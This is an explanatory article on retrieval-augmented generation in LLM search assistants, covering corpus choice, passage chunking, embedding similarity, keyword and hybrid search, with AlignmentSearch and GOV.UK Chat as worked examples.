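# Retrieval-augmented generation in LLM search assistants: how retrieved text shapes the answer

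## What a retrieval-augmented search assistant is and how one answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model that reads relevant documents before it writes. A search assistant that uses RAG searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question, gives that text to the model along with the question, and shows the user the model's answer, often with links to the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, splits the process into a retrieval phase, in which a search system finds relevant documents, and a generation phase, in which a language model composes a tailored answer. A classical search engine stops after the retrieval phase and leaves the reading to the user, whereas many users of an assistant will never open the documents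 behind its answer.

### What the model can do alone, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. After the words "The capital of Peru is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Lima", because training adjusted its parameters, the many numbers inside it, until its predictions fitted a huge body of text that repeats this fact many times. The model doesn't look the fact up. What a model can state from its parameters alone, without being given a document, is called its parametric knowledge.

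Parametric knowledge has two drawbacks for a reference tool. It is dated, because the parameters stay fixed after training ends. It is also hard to trace, because the parameters carry no record of which page a fact came from, so neither the user nor the developer can look up the source of an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, made both criticisms of the models of their day and added that these models may produce "hallucinations", fluent statements that have no basis. Because an invented answer looks just like a remembered one, the lack of a traceable source makes this problem worse.

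Retrieval gets around the problem by changing the model's input. The probabilities of the next token depend on the preceding text, a dependence that engineers call conditioning. An operator can therefore change an answer by changing that text, without changing the model's parameters. If a news report about last week's election comes before the question "Who is the president?", the name in the report becomes a likely continuation, even though the model's training ended a year before the vote. The user can also open the report to check the answer.

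A search assistant's corpus is the collection of documents it can search. Most documents are too long to give to the language model whole, so software cuts them into passages (also called "chunks"), and the passage is the unit that the system stores, finds and inserts. A separate model computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get nearby embeddings. A vector store is a database that holds these embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query's embedding. The retriever is the component that takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages. The generator is the language model that writes the answer, and its context is everything it reads before answering: the operator's instructions, the passages, the conversation so far and the question.

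### The origin of the method, and how it differs from fine-tuning

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, named the method retrieval-augmented generation. Earlier systems had combined a retriever with a language model, but only to pick out a span of words from a document as the answer. Their system wrote free text, producing each token from the question, a retrieved passage and the tokens already written. It retrieved from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. In one test, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each pair with one question written by a model with retrieval and one by a similar model without it. They judged the retrieval model's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's in 7.1%. On one set of questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage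 contained the answer. In such cases, the model can draw on its parametric knowledge or on passages that hold clues to the answer without stating it.

The usual alternative to retrieval is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so new facts become part of its parametric knowledge and are as hard to date, trace or withdraw as the rest. Retrieval leaves the facts in documents, where an editor can correct them one by one.

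Lewis and colleagues showed the practical difference with an experiment. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one ("Who is the President of Peru?"), first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus and then with a 2018 copy. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, so about three answers in ten were wrong even when the dates matched. When the dates didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy and to 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy. The parameters were the same throughout, so the change of documents accounts for the whole difference in accuracy.

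The two techniques can also work together. In that original system, the researchers used pairs of questions and answers to fine-tune both the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions. Many later assistants use a finished model without this fine-tuning and rely on written instructions to make it use the passages.

### One question through AlignmentSearch

AlignmentSearch is a good example of the simpler design because it was small and its builders described nearly all of it. Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University, built it in 2023 to answer questions about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. A member of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the writing on alignment, had offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take newcomers through common misunderstandings. Several people tried,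 and *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a slide deck from 13 April, lists five demonstrations, including AlignmentSearch.

Most of the work came before any user typed a question. The students started from the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of papers, forum posts and other writing on alignment that other researchers had released in June 2022. They cut it into blocks of around 220 tokens, roughly a long paragraph each, with some padding. To every block they attached the author and title of the document it came from. A paragraph by the researcher Paul Christiano about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) will seldom contain his name, so without the label a search for his views on the subject could easily miss it. An OpenAI model then computed an embedding for each block. Embedding the full 1.2 gigabytes of text cost about $50.

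One early user asked the chatbot, "Why do people think AI is an existential risk?" The system computed an embedding of the question and searched for the blocks with the nearest embeddings. It then sent ChatGPT a prompt containing those blocks, the question and instructions on how to cite sources. ChatGPT returned a short paragraph with three numbered citations. According to this answer, people fear for humanity's survival because a superintelligent system that improves itself might turn humans into paper clips, but some find the problem too vague or too unlikely to take priority over other issues. One source supported both statements. A second supported a sentence on the need for technical safety research, and a third supported a remark that skilful AI development might increase human power without adding to the risk.

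Only about half of that paragraph answers the question. The rest is most likely there because the search found blocks on a similar topic and the generator summarised them. A person with the same general knowledge but no blocks to summarise would be unlikely to have moved on to research priorities.

If the user asked a follow-up question, AlignmentSearch also put the user's last four queries and ChatGPT's previous response in the prompt. It kept the history this short because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the builders wanted most of that room for source material. A follow-up like "And why would it do that?" would therefore work, but an answer from three turns earlier would no longer be in the prompt.

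The students judged the answers far better than those ChatGPT gave without the passages, and at least as good as those of two stronger systems, GPT-4 and Bing's search chatbot. This was their impression from using the systems, and they reported no scored test. The user who had asked about existential risk complained that the chatbot had trouble with basic questions, and the builders agreed that it sometimes did. They had seen fewer such errors with the full dataset, which was not yet online.

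### Editorial choices in a small corpus

The AlignmentSearch team also made editorial decisions. They removed LessWrong posts with negative karma, the forum's tally of readers' votes, to make the chatbot less likely to repeat foolish material. They planned to make the search favour stampy.ai, a curated set of questions and answers about AI safety. They kept LessWrong posts on subjects other than AI because these occasionally supplied just the right passage.

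These choices shape the answers before anyone asks a question. A post that LessWrong readers voted below zero cannot reach the generator, whether they found it muddled or merely disagreed with it. Extra weight for stampy.ai would mean that one group of editors supplied more of the evidence, and probably more of the wording, across a wide range of questions. Leaving everything in would also have been a choice, and quite possibly a worse one. But a user who sees a fluent paragraph with three citations cannot tell from it which documents were excluded.

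AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, based its own chatbot on AlignmentSearch. Its launch announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, describes the same sequence of splitting, embedding, retrieving and prompting, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the initial generator. The team had revised the dataset to put quality ahead of quantity and had set up a process that regularly fetched new articles from selected sources. The chatbot offered three levels of complexity, which used the same passages and differed only in the prompt's instructions. The team was still considering fine-tuning a model on human-written answers.

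According to its public page, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* contains 14,271 documents, including research papers, company blogs and video transcripts. The maintainers warn people who want to train models on the data that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". The warning seems just as relevant to a chatbot that searches the data, since a retriever can only draw on the mixture of documents it has. StampyAI's code repository for the dataset includes a script that finds forum posts without the required topic tags and marks them for removal from the vector store.

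Some answers skip the generator. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives a human-written answer from the site if one exists and generates one only if none does. An undated fundraising page, Stampys AI Safety Info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, promises "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to end in human extinction. It is reasonable for such a site to want MIRI's approval, though a different editor would not have picked that standard.

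### Fixed corpora, the live web, and who uses them

Both of these chatbots have a fixed corpus, meaning that the operator chooses it and it changes only when the operator updates it. A fixed corpus can still be current. AISafety.info's corpus updates automatically, but it counts as fixed because the updates come from sources the team picked beforehand.

Assistants that search the live web draw on a much less controlled collection. Google says in its guidance for website owners that its AI search features use retrieval-augmented generation, with its ordinary ranking systems finding up-to-date pages in its search index. The features also use "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time to gather more material. Google influences the result through its ranking, but it does not select the documents one by one. Anyone can publish a page that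 may end up in an answer, and the same question may draw on different pages next week. A fixed corpus will have larger gaps, but its operator can list its contents, delete a bad document, and put the same question to the same texts twice.

The live-web variety reaches by far the most people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, reach more than 2.5 billion users. That figure comes from Google and presumably includes many people who wanted a list of links and got a summary above it. Specialists disagree about whether such answers will displace the list. Hagen and colleagues report that, of the 30 participants in the 2025 seminar who answered that question beforehand, 16 said no and 13 said yes.

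Assistants that search a fixed corpus are spreading with less publicity. Igbekele and Daramola (2026) note in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* that organisations increasingly build software products on retrieval-augmented generation. The British government is widening access to GOV.UK Chat, an experimental assistant that works the same way, as Government Digital Service explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Companies also point assistants at their internal files, though they may not know what those files contain. Sayyad (2026) observes in *Companies can build RAG in days* that a demonstration over a few documents is easy, but that trouble starts with real company data, where documents contradict one another, some are out of date, and useful information sits in spreadsheets and scanned pages.

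## The corpus: what the assistant can and cannot draw on

A search assistant can look up only what is in its corpus, so its answers depend partly on the corpus. When Lewis and colleagues gave their system a copy of Wikipedia from the wrong year, its accuracy on questions about world leaders fell from about 70% to 12% when the copy was too new and 4% when it was too old.

The low figures result from scoring answers against a list from a different year than the encyclopedia. The questions carried no date, so a system that read a 2018 encyclopedia and named the 2018 president answered correctly, but the researchers marked it wrong because they used the 2016 list. Accuracy was probably 12% in this case, rather than the 4% in the reverse case, because a 2018 article about a presidency often still mentions the previous president, whose name the system can pick up by mistake. A 2016 article is unlikely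 to name someone who took office in 2017.

That generator had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and a modern one has much more parametric knowledge that might compete with the documents. But deployed assistants now undergo small versions of the same swap every day. According to *Message Queue consumption*, part of the technical documentation for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, each change to a page on GOV.UK triggers a message to the assistant's index. Software then replaces the changed passages and deletes those from withdrawn pages, so the assistant's next answer can differ even though the model is the same.

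### Coverage, currency, selection and retrievability

Four properties of a corpus most affect the answers. Coverage is whether any document contains the answer. Currency is whether the documents are up to date. Selection is who decides what goes in, and by what rule. Retrievability is how easily the search finds a document that is in the corpus.

Suppose a town council's assistant searches the council's own guidance, and a resident asks whether she needs permission to keep a caravan on her drive. If no page deals with caravans, the corpus lacks coverage, and the assistant should reply that it found nothing on the subject. If it instead answers from parametric knowledge, the answer will probably reflect other councils' rules, and the assistant may link to an unrelated page, such as one about dropped kerbs.

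If the council changed its rule in April and the index still holds the March page, the resident gets a clear but outdated answer. This is harder to notice than a gap, because nothing seems to be missing. The link may lead her to the correct rule, since the index is a separate copy and the website itself is up to date, but she will find out only if she clicks.

Selection is the hardest to judge from an answer. The council might load its guidance but leave out the appeal decisions in which inspectors overruled it. The resident would then read the rule without learning that people often succeed in challenging it. Leaving out the appeals could be sensible, since most residents want the rule. Every operator has to decide what to exclude, as AlignmentSearch's builders did when they dropped posts with negative karma.

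Researchers measure a document's retrievability by running a large set of queries and counting how many return it within the first *k* results. For a search engine, *k* might be the ten links on the first page, while for an assistant it is the number of passages the software puts in the prompt, which may be as low as three. If *k* is three, a page that ranks fourth for every query never reaches the prompt, so deleting it would not change any answers.

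*Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) reports such a case in a test on policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One question concerned the laws on reporting infectious diseases. The three passages nearest to it were irrelevant, and the answer scored zero for faithfulness to the sources. When the system instead fetched ten candidates from the same documents and had a second model reorder them before it kept three, the score rose to 0.80. The test had only ten questions, so it is little more than an illustration, and the reordering lowered the faithfulness score on three of the other nine.

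Larger tests show that the problem is common, though its frequency varies widely. When Lewis and colleagues' system checked factual claims against Wikipedia, an article with the right evidence was among its first ten results for 90% of claims. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) searched a corpus of 1,585 research papers on language processing using 4,303 questions from readers. The corpus contained the evidence for every question, but the first 50 results included only 25% to 30% of it, depending on the method. This is probably partly because the readers had a particular paper in mind, and a question like "Which datasets did they use?" fits hundreds of papers equally well.

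Users cannot tell poor retrievability from poor coverage, because in both cases the assistant finds nothing or answers from irrelevant text. The operator can tell them apart by looking for the document by hand, and needs to do so because a missing document requires a new page, while one that exists but wasn't retrieved requires a better search.

### Why "not in the corpus" differs from "false"

If the resident asks about a caravan permit scheme and the search returns nothing useful, the assistant can fairly report that it found no page about one. Claiming that the council has no such scheme requires more support, either a page that rules the scheme out or good reason to think that any real scheme would have a page and that the search would find it.

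How much an empty search should count as evidence that something doesn't exist depends on how often the search would miss it if it did. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a scheme exists. If the assistant would miss an existing scheme 70% of the time, because the corpus has no page on it or the search fails to find the page, an empty result lowers that probability only to 41%. If the assistant would miss it 5% of the time, the probability falls to just under 5%. A council's list of its own car parks is presumably complete, so a car park that isn't on the list probably doesn't exist. Few parts of a corpus are that complete, so an assistant that answers "no" because it found nothing is usually overstating its evidence.

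### How software cuts documents into passages

The vector store holds passages, so someone has to decide where each passage begins and ends. That decision comes before any question is asked, and it partly determines what the assistant can retrieve.

The simplest method is to cut the text at a fixed length, as Lewis and colleagues did when they divided Wikipedia into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words. In many systems, each passage also repeats the end of the one before. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), for example, uses fixed-size passages of 512 characters with an overlap of 128. Other methods use the text's structure or meaning to decide where to cut. Recursive splitting cuts at paragraph breaks first, then at line breaks and finally at spaces if a piece is still too long. Semantic splitting compares the embeddings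 of neighbouring sentences and cuts where their similarity drops. Splitting by heading turns the text under each heading into one passage.

A bad cut can separate a rule from its exception. The council's page might contain these two sentences:

> Residents may keep one caravan on their own drive without applying for permission, except in conservation areas, where they need to apply first.

If a passage happens to end after "permission", the next one begins with "This does not apply" and does not mention caravans. Its embedding will be close to those of texts on conservation areas. The resident's question will probably retrieve the passage with the rule and miss the one with the exception. The generator then answers that she needs no permission and links to the right page. If she lives in a conservation area, that answer is wrong, even though the retrieved passage supports every word of it.

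The risk is easy to work out if cuts fall at random points in the text. Let *L* be the length of the rule and exception together, *W* the length of a passage and *O* the overlap, with *L* no longer than *W*. The chance that no passage contains both sentences whole is

(*L* − 1 − *O*) / (*W* − *O*),

or zero if that comes out negative. The two sentences above run to 163 characters. With passages of 512 characters and no overlap, a cut separates or damages them 32% of the time. An overlap of 128 characters reduces this to 9%, and an overlap of half a passage removes the risk altogether for a pair this short. But half-passage overlap doubles the size of the index, as *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) points out, and near-copies of the same text may then take up two places in the results.

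Splitting by heading would keep this pair together without any overlap, but it always separates a rule from its exception when the exception has its own heading. A common remedy is to attach the headings above a passage to its text. The exception then enters the vector store labelled "Caravans > Conservation areas", and a search about caravans is more likely to retrieve it.

### What the comparisons of splitting methods found

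Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, compared 36 ways of splitting documents into passages, using texts from six fields, including law, health and physics. They scored the first five results on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for useful passages near the top. The best method overall put two paragraphs in each passage, with one paragraph shared between neighboring passages, and scored 0.459. Splitting at a fixed number of characters scored 0.244. The paragraph method ranked a fully supporting passage first for 24% of questions, compared with 2% to 3% for fixed-size splitting.

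The fixed passages behind those poor figures were only 100 characters long, about one sentence. A fragment that short can seldom support a whole answer, wherever the cuts fall. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of where the software cuts with the effect of passage length.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues separated the two by giving the fixed passages the same average length as the others in each document, around 250 tokens. They had a language model identify sections in text without its headings, then cut the text at those boundaries. Their score, also from 0 to 1, measured how much of the evidence the first ten results covered, with more credit for evidence near the top. Cutting at section boundaries raised the score from about 0.36 to 0.40 on 200 Wikipedia articles and from 0.098 to 0.117 on the research papers. Attaching the headings to each passage added about 0.01 more on both.

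They also ran a placebo test, attaching headings from unrelated documents. These didn't help on Wikipedia and made results slightly worse on the research papers, so headings seem to help because they carry information about the passage, not just because they add words. The gains are small, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues did not test whether they lead to better answers. The experiment is still the better guide of the two, and it suggests that cutting documents sensibly is worthwhile but won't make up for a search that misses most of the evidence.

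Despite the arithmetic, Bennani (2026) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive. Her test used Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine. Many of these ask for a name or a date, which a cut will rarely split. An operator whose documents are full of conditions and exemptions has more reason to try overlap, and should probably test it on questions whose answers depend on those clauses.

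### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, an example from a large public service, answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, began work on it in 2023. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, it first ran on the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude.

"Guidance published on GOV.UK" means a fairly small part of the site. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, reports that about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages reach the vector store. Software uses each page's metadata, the labels that describe it, to remove whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with material the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot. According to *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*, a configuration file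 determines which content goes into the index. The index excludes withdrawn pages and pages in languages other than English. Filtering by type is a sensible way to protect privacy across so many pages, but it also removes any useful page of an excluded type, and the user has no way of knowing that page existed.

The software splits the remaining content at its headings, which yields roughly 700,000 passages, or about seven per page. In March 2025 the developers considered using a Google search product instead but decided against it. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) explains why. Google's automatic splitting could be adjusted only by size, whereas splitting at headings lets the assistant link to the exact part of a page. Each passage the model receives comes with a description of its page and the headings above it.

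Editors influence how documents are ranked as well as which ones are in the corpus. The team reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and, with content design specialists, gave each type a weight that the system combines with similarity of meaning. According to Government Digital Service, the weights are meant to bring up more current and relevant material. A document of a low-weighted type passes the filter into the corpus, but it has to match the question more closely than others to affect an answer.

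The index normally keeps up with the website, but the documentation describes one way it can fall behind. If an update message causes an error the developers did not foresee, the software discards the message and doesn't try again, on the assumption that someone must fix the code first. Until then, the old passages presumably stay in the index and the assistant keeps using them.

When the published guidance covers only part of a question, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer and points to the nearest available page. It is designed not to answer questions outside the scope of the guidance. Early users sometimes got no answer even though the guidance existed, because the system couldn't confidently handle the way they had worded the question. Its team responded by having it ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK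 Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

The team had run two pilots by then. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many of the "inaccurate" ones dealt with only part of the question. The average answer took 10.7 seconds. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, though these percentages appear to be based on only 45 responses.

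The service opened to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). They asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users at that point, so only a small minority had tried the assistant. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as experimental. New users see one screen explaining its purpose and scope, and another encouraging them to check answers against the linked sources.

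They have good reason to check. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the British public, tried the assistant on common tax questions in May. Some answers were good, but LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes two that left out a condition. The assistant said no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. LITRG also asked, as a pensioner with a £33,000 pension, whether to repay the winter fuel payment. The answer opened with a plain no, which is right only if the person's total taxable income, including any beyond the pension, stays within £35,000. Further down, the answer did suggest checking the threshold. An outside tester can't easily tell whether the search missed the passage with the condition or the model received it and gave it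 too little weight.

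## Semantic similarity: how passages are chosen

Once software has cut the corpus into passages, the retriever has to pick the few that the generator will read. Most retrievers rank passages with a dual encoder (also called a bi-encoder), a model that computes one embedding for the query and one for each passage and never reads the two texts together. A passage's score is the inner product of the two embeddings:

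*s*(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁ × *p*₁ + *q*₂ × *p*₂ + …

with one term for each of the *d* numbers in an embedding. Engineers call *d* the dimension. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings, so it depends only on the angle between them. Nearly all current models scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the two measures equal.

The encoder doesn't need the query to embed a passage, so software can embed the whole corpus in advance and embed only the query when a user asks something. The drawback, as Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia point out in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), is that compressing each passage into a single embedding loses fine detail. Because the encoder does this before anyone has asked a question, the query can't influence which details the embedding keeps.

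### A two-dimensional example

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a ranking can go wrong. Suppose the resident from the earlier example asks, "Do I need permission to keep a caravan on my drive?", and the encoder gives her question the embedding (0.8, 0.6). One passage in the council's corpus reads, "Residents often ask whether they need permission to keep a caravan on their drive. Our planning team can help." This passage repeats her wording but doesn't answer her question, and its embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The answer is in another passage, which uses different words, "Householders may station a touring vehicle within their boundary without consent," and has the embedding (1, 0).

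The passage that repeats the question scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, higher than the passage that answers it, which scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. If the assistant inserts only the top passage, the generator receives only a restatement of her question and has to abstain or answer from parametric knowledge.

Similarity is a number computed from two texts, whereas relevance is whether a passage bears on what the user wants to know. Both caravan passages are relevant, but only one contains enough information for a reader to work out the answer. That answer could still be false. An outdated version of the council's rule would probably score about as high as the current one, because the wording is nearly the same and the formula ignores a passage's date and authority.

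### How training shapes the scores

Training pushes similarity towards relevance. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, describe a typical procedure. They started from about 500,000 search queries, each with at least one passage that people had marked as relevant. For each query, the encoder embedded one matching passage and several non-matching ones, including passages that belonged to other queries in the same batch. Training then adjusted the encoder's parameters to reduce this loss:

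loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*q*, *p*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*q*, *p*)/τ) ]

Here *p*⁺ is the matching passage, the sum runs over all the passages being compared, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The fraction is the probability that the encoder in effect assigns to the right passage. In some of their models τ was 0.02. At that setting, the caravan passage with the answer would get a probability of about 0.03% against its rival. The loss would be 8, compared with nearly zero if the scores were reversed, so training on this pair would correct the mistake quickly.

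However, the encoder learns only the distinctions that its training pairs require. A random non-matching passage, such as one about school dinners, teaches it to tell topics apart. Teaching it the difference between mentioning a question and answering it requires "hard negatives", passages that seem relevant but don't answer the question. Engineers often find these by running a search and keeping high-ranking passages that nobody marked as relevant. Some of these passages are good answers that the annotators never saw, and using them as negatives teaches the encoder to rank good answers lower.

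The retriever could compare the query with every passage. For GOV.UK Chat's 700,000 passages and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, that would take about 700 million multiplications, which a modern computer does in a fraction of a second. For 500 million passages and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it would take about two trillion multiplications per query, and the embeddings would fill about eight terabytes. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which groups or links nearby embeddings in advance and then compares the query only with those in the most promising regions. This is much faster but sometimes misses a passage that a full comparison would find.

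### Negation, exact names and combined conditions

"Caravans are allowed in conservation areas" and "Caravans are not allowed in conservation areas" share a subject and nearly every word, so a dual encoder will tend to place them close together. This is harmless if the resident asks whether caravans are allowed there, since either sentence would answer her and the generator can read the "not". Negation in the query is more of a problem, because a search for areas where caravans *don't* need permission can easily return passages about areas where they do. Shah and colleagues say that single embeddings often lose negation, but they give no test scores, so it's unclear how often current encoders do this.

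The evidence on names and numbers is better. A rare acronym or new product code may appear too seldom in an encoder's training data for the encoder to represent it well, which is one reason *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives for adding keyword search to a physics assistant. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 830 hard questions and a fixed corpus of 100,195 web pages. People checked that the corpus contains the evidence for each question. Language models wrote their own search queries, which were full of quoted phrases and exact figures, such as *"90+7" attendance 61700*. The model gpt-oss-20b answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method of keyword search, and 41.7% with an eight-billion-parameter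 embedding model searching the same passages.

Questions that combine several conditions are harder still. A typical BrowseComp-Plus question describes a person or event through a list of clues, and the evidence is spread over about six documents. When Chen and colleagues used each whole question as the query, the best embedding model returned only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its first five results and 47.7% in its first hundred. A single embedding has to represent all the clues at once, so it may not be very close to a page that covers only one of them.

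### A limit on what embeddings can retrieve

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If a corpus has *n* passages and the assistant inserts the *k* with the highest scores, there are C(*n*, *k*) different sets it might need to insert, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that for a fixed dimension, once there are enough possible sets, no query can return some of them. Their theorem requires every passage in the set to outscore every passage outside it by a gap of at least 2γ. A retriever can then produce all the sets only if

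C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

The proof starts from the fact that any two different sets of the same size each contain a passage that the other lacks. With the query for one set, that set's passage must score 2γ higher than the other passage, and with the query for the other set, the reverse must hold. The two queries must therefore lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. Because every query has length 1, these balls all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* small ones. If there are more sets than that, at least one has no query that retrieves it.

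For a million passages and a gap of 0.2, the theorem requires at least 52 dimensions when *k* is 10, 425 when *k* is 100 and 3,296 when *k* is 1,000. Embeddings in current use often have around 1,000 dimensions, and the largest have about 4,000, so the theorem by itself doesn't limit an assistant that inserts ten passages.

In practice, more dimensions are needed than this minimum. Weller and colleagues optimized the embeddings directly, without requiring them to represent any text, until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. This took 19 dimensions for 100 documents, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4. They extended the trend to estimate that 4,096 dimensions would stop being enough at about 250 million documents, but this is a long extrapolation from a curve fitted to 45 dimensions or fewer. If the gap is not required, roughly 2*k* dimensions are enough for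 a corpus of any size, but only if the computer stores the numbers with unlimited precision.

The LIMIT dataset tests real models with 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct answers come from the same 46 profiles, and a small version of the test contains only those. The table gives recall, the share of correct profiles that the search found.

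| System | 50,000 profiles, first 100 results | 46 profiles, first 2 results |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (single embedding) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding (single embedding) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single embedding) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The theorem can't fully explain such poor scores on such easy questions. Freely adjusted embeddings solve the small version with 12 dimensions, but models with 4,096 dimensions fail it. Weller and colleagues accept that this points to other weaknesses. Unfamiliar material doesn't seem to be the cause, since training a model on similar profiles raised its recall in the first ten results only to 2.8%. A likely reason is that each profile lists dozens of unrelated likes, and a single embedding can't keep them all distinct. If so, this problem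 should be smaller in a corpus of short passages that each cover one topic.

The theorem covers only models with one embedding per text, and it doesn't apply when users would accept a few wrong results. It also can't be used to predict which combinations will fail. Larger embeddings are only a partial remedy. Killingback and colleagues found that extra dimensions brought steadily smaller gains on searches like those in training and made results worse on some other kinds of search.

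### Keyword search alongside embeddings

BM25 gives a passage points for each query word it contains:

points for a word = rarity × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the passage, and rarity is higher for words that few passages contain. The setting *k*₁ controls how much repetition counts, and *b* controls how much a passage's length lowers its score. BM25 finds a form number or surname reliably but can't connect "glasses" with "spectacles". When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small LIMIT profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding.

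Comparisons between BM25 and embedding search depend heavily on BM25's settings. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of BrowseComp-Plus questions with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3 embeddings. Meng and colleagues traced much of BM25's weakness on that corpus to default settings that penalise length too little for web pages of several thousand words. With better settings, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on whole pages rose from 25.9% to 50.6%, above the 42.1% it reached with the embeddings. The team chose those settings using the test questions, which favours BM25, but BM25 also beat the embeddings on short passages, where the team kept the default settings. Results also vary with the software used to run BM25. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), two implementations scored 0.656 and 0.459 on the same collection of COVID-19 research.

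Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results, often by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 0.0317 points, more than the 0.0307 for one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other. Using ranks avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosines, but it ignores how far ahead a passage was. In a test on patents, *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the two scores improved the ranking for all five embedding models. The gains were modest and relatively larger for the weaker models. Reciprocal rank fusion improved the ranking for only two of the five, by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made it slightly worse for two others.

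Hybrid search is an easy safeguard for a corpus full of names, codes and section numbers. It wouldn't help with the caravan question, because keyword search would also favour the passage that repeats the resident's words.

### Reranking

A reranker is more likely than the initial search to detect that a passage only restates the question, or that a "not" reverses its meaning. The usual kind is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and a passage together and scores the pair. It has to run once for every passage and can't do any of that work in advance, so systems use it only on the candidates from the faster initial search.

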